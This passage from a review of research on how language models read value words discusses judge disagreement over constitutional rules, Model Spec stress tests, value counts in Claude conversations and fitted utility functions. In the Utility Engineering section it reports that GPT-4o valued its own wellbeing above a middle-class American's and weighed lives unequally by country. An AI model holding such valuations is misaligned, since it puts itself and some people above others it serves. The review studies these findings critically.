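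(100 + 100 + 0 + 33 + 67 + 67) / 6 ≈ 61%

The figure therefore depends on a few blanket labels and is almost no help in judging how a definition affects an individual claim. The paraphrase floor of 22.2% also comes from blanket labels. Both paraphrases of the definition by Lazer and colleagues produced "exclude" for every claim, so they differed from the original in the same four batches. When the researchers had Sonnet label one of those batches again with an identical prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude". Mamaev and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample is twelve batches rather than 600 texts. The figures for Gemma (17.2%) and Qwen (14.3%) are better guides, although both models answered "indeterminate" for roughly three-quarters of the claims or more.

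### Principles that models read differently

Developers also use value words to train models. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and compares responses using written principles, and developers train a model on the results. If the judging model takes "fair" in a principle to mean dividing things according to need, the trained model will learn to divide them that way.

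In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models judge responses from real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models were unanimous in less than half of the cases. For a rule about equality and fair treatment, and another about wanting only humanity's benefit, they were unanimous in less than 15%.

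Five judges can often fail to be unanimous even when they share a common reading of a rule. If each departed from that reading at random in one case out of ten, they would fail to be unanimous in 41% of cases. For that figure to exceed 85%, each would have to depart from it in nearly a third of cases, so random slips are unlikely to explain the most disputed rules.

The wording of the rules may explain more. Under Anthropic's original principles, a judge picks which of two responses better supports a value such as equality. He and colleagues turned each principle into a requirement that a single response either meets or fails. A judge must then decide how much support is enough, and must give a verdict even when the conversation has nothing to do with the rule. When a user asks for a recipe, one judge could say that the reply fails to "clearly recognize" a right to equality because it never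 mentions equality. Another could pass it because it does nothing against equality. The two might understand equality in the same way and disagree only about what the rule requires.

He and colleagues borrow two remedies from law. One is to tell the judges how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such guidance. The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. The researchers prompted one model with twelve interpretive strategies to simulate twelve interpreters, and had another model propose new wordings. They measured disagreement by entropy:

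H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. With two possible verdicts, H is 0 when everyone agrees, 1 for an even split, and about 0.41 when one interpreter in twelve dissents. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, the average fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

Making a rule less demanding can reduce disagreement. In the published list of revisions, a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty becomes a duty not to promote or condone them. (The text describes the change in the opposite direction, but the two duties differ either way.) A recipe satisfies the weaker rule and arguably fails the stronger one, so interpreters will agree about recipes more easily under the weaker rule. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial shift in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that more consistent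 judgements don't necessarily match what a rule's author intended.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this approach treats disagreement as noise. They argue that people can reasonably disagree about what benefits humanity, and that even if all five judges had agreed, they would still have picked one reading, and the choice would have been harder to notice. Which view is right seems to depend on whether anybody entitled to settle the meaning has done so. If the garden's members had voted that fairness means division by need, a judge that went by hours would be wrong, and a clearer rule would help. Without such a vote, a clearer rule would settle the question for the members.

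In a larger study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. They generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and collected answers from twelve models. In more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests they analysed, at least two models differed significantly in how strongly they favoured one of the values.

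Much of that divergence may be about how important a value is rather than what the value word means. For example, one user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. One model could write the paragraph and another could add caveats even if both judged the claim misleading, because they might weigh that differently against doing what the user asked. The scores also depend on how one model, Claude 4 Opus, grounded each value. For each request, it wrote a scale running from answers that strongly oppose a value to answers that strongly favour it, and the researchers placed all twelve answers on that scale. With a scale written by another model, they might have found different priorities.

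Differences in meaning are easier to see among the three models that judged whether answers complied with the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all received the complete document, yet any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude counted the omission of well-established theories as a violation of factual accuracy.

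Differences in strictness can explain only part of the disagreement. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%. If Claude had simply been stricter, it would have flagged every answer that o3 flagged, and the two would have disagreed on 12.6% of answers. They disagreed on 32.5%. o3 and Gemini flagged almost equal shares and still disagreed on 23%. Some of this may be random inconsistency, but Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the principles. Developers have since replaced all these models. Newer ones may agree more often, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues would not find that any more reassuring.

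A model may also have to estimate how much something matters to a particular person. In a growing number of systems, a user describes her preferences in ordinary language, and the software prompts a model to estimate how much she would pay for different options. It then fits a utility function, which gives each option a score, to the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Suppose a model estimated that someone would pay $100 to avoid her first change of planes and $60 to avoid a second, but only $120 to avoid both. These answers would rank the flights consistently, but the first two amounts add up to $160 rather than $120, and value weights depend on the size of the differences between options.

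### Values counted in conversations

The values that a model expresses are harder to study, because it produces them in response to whatever users ask. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for them in 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's model Claude in one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on facts, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values in each one with short phrases such as "intellectual curiosity". They counted any normative consideration that seemed to guide Claude's answer, stated or not, but to protect users' privacy they counted only the values that users stated outright.

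The search produced 3,307 distinct values for Claude. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), and transparency (17.4%). Others were specific to certain tasks, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%.

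Human reviewers found that the labels accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. Like the matching study with Brazilian and British students, this result is good evidence about the topic of a value word but not about its grounding. Users stated "authenticity" more often than any other value, most of all when working on marketing content, fiction and career materials. An advertisement that sounds authentic may have little in common with an authentic character in a novel, but both get the same label.

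In 20.1% of the exchanges in which a user expressed a value and Claude supported it, Claude expressed the same value. Claude may have adopted the user's meaning or only repeated the user's word. A designer could find out by asking the user and Claude separately which of two drafts is more authentic.

Using Claude to identify the values creates another problem. Huang and colleagues report that many of the values fit the aims that guided Claude's training, which were to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they acknowledge that this training may predispose Claude to find helpfulness. Labels from another company's model would be a useful check. The counts also vary with the prompt. Claude found user values in 45.1% of conversations when prompted to extract them, but in 64.3% when prompted to classify how it had reacted to them.

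The taxonomy sometimes shows more about a word's meaning than single labels do. For example, it separates patient autonomy from learner autonomy and team autonomy, which indicates how the meaning of "autonomy" changes with the setting. Huang and colleagues claim only to describe patterns in Claude's answers, not properties of the model itself. About nine-tenths of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced, so the frequencies mostly describe an older model.

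### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make much stronger claims about what models value. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. To the choices they fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ²:

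P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher and both variances are 1, a model chooses x about 76% of the time. Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula, this one lets some outcomes have more variable utilities than others.

The utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Random choices would form a cycle (x over y, y over z, but z over x) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models get larger. They also calculated exchange rates between outcomes and found that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

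The exchange rates need careful reading. For a number N of some good X, the researchers fitted U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X. If two goods have the same slope a, the rate between them is

exp((b_Y − b_X) / a)

Suppose a model's utility for one life in country Y is 0.69 higher than for one in country X. One life in Y is then worth two in X if the slope is 1, but ten if the slope is 0.3, although the preference between single lives is the same. A shallow slope means the model responds weakly to the number of lives, so a large exchange rate may partly reflect a poor sense of quantity. That can't fully explain the bias, because a model that valued lives in both countries equally would have no utility gap between them.

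The basic finding has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) put 102,960 questions about teaching to GPT-5.1 in December 2025 and found that 99.78% of triples had no cycles.

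That last number is less surprising than it looks. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each of 48 teaching principles: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. A model that always ranked the three kinds in that order, and chose at random between two scenarios of the same kind, would avoid cycles in about 97% of triples. GPT-5.1 still produced fewer than a tenth as many cycles as that model would.

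The study also compared GPT-5.1 with 23 experts who had rated the same principles. The model mostly agreed with the experts where they agreed with one another. It was also consistent where they disagreed, for example in favouring emotional responsiveness. The experts disagreed partly about what good emotional support involves. Of the 17 who answered a follow-up question, eight thought the system should notice stress and refer the learner to a person, one wanted it to provide support itself, and eight thought both could be right. The model's coherent ranking therefore reflects one answer to a question on which the experts have different groundings.

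Others question whether such rankings describe a model in general. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found survived changes in phrasing and translation into seven languages, but the setting in which a company deploys a model can reshape its preferences. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) tested models on many rephrasings of moral scenarios and found important inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have missed. These results are compatible because averages can be very orderly even when the individual answers are not. Mazeika and colleagues average each choice over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks the option labeled "A" will look indifferent between the two.

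Even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't show what a model means by a value word, because researchers ask the model only for overall comparisons. GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. The model might give little weight to treating people equally, or its training might have produced a reading of equality that favours people in poorer countries, although the high value it put on lives in Japan doesn't fit the second explanation. The same method could help decide between these explanations if researchers instead asked "Which of these outcomes is fairer?" and fitted a separate function to the answers. That function would be the model's alignment function for fairness, and people could answer the same questions.

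### What a model states and what it does

A forced choice is only a statement about what the model would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer had the highest fitted utility of all the options. For the largest models, it did more than 60% of the time. This is far above chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities don't explain a good share of the answers, and the answers are still only statements about what the model would do.

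*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments. It reports that preferences can predict a model's choices between outcomes well and still fail to work as incentives for its behaviour. This makes the original claim that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions look less secure than the claim that their choices are coherent.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers models' preferences from the actions they choose when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a model that screens patients orders a further test whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. This threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test, since the expected harms are equal at 10% (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the model's answer, when asked, is that a missed case is only twice as bad, that answer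 conflicts with its actions. The study found that preferences inferred from choices described models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

In the screening example, everyone can agree on what counts as a missed case, but with a value word, a researcher first has to decide which action serves the value. Suppose a model's stated top priority is fairness, and it then divides the crates by the logbook. A researcher who shares Ruth's grounding would record a gap between the model's values and its actions, while one who shares Owen's would record none. Before calling the model inconsistent, the researcher could ask it which of the two plans is fairer, under the same instructions it had when it divided the crates. If it picks division by need, its action conflicts with its stated priority, but if it picks the logbook, it may only be using "fair" in a different sense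 from the researcher.
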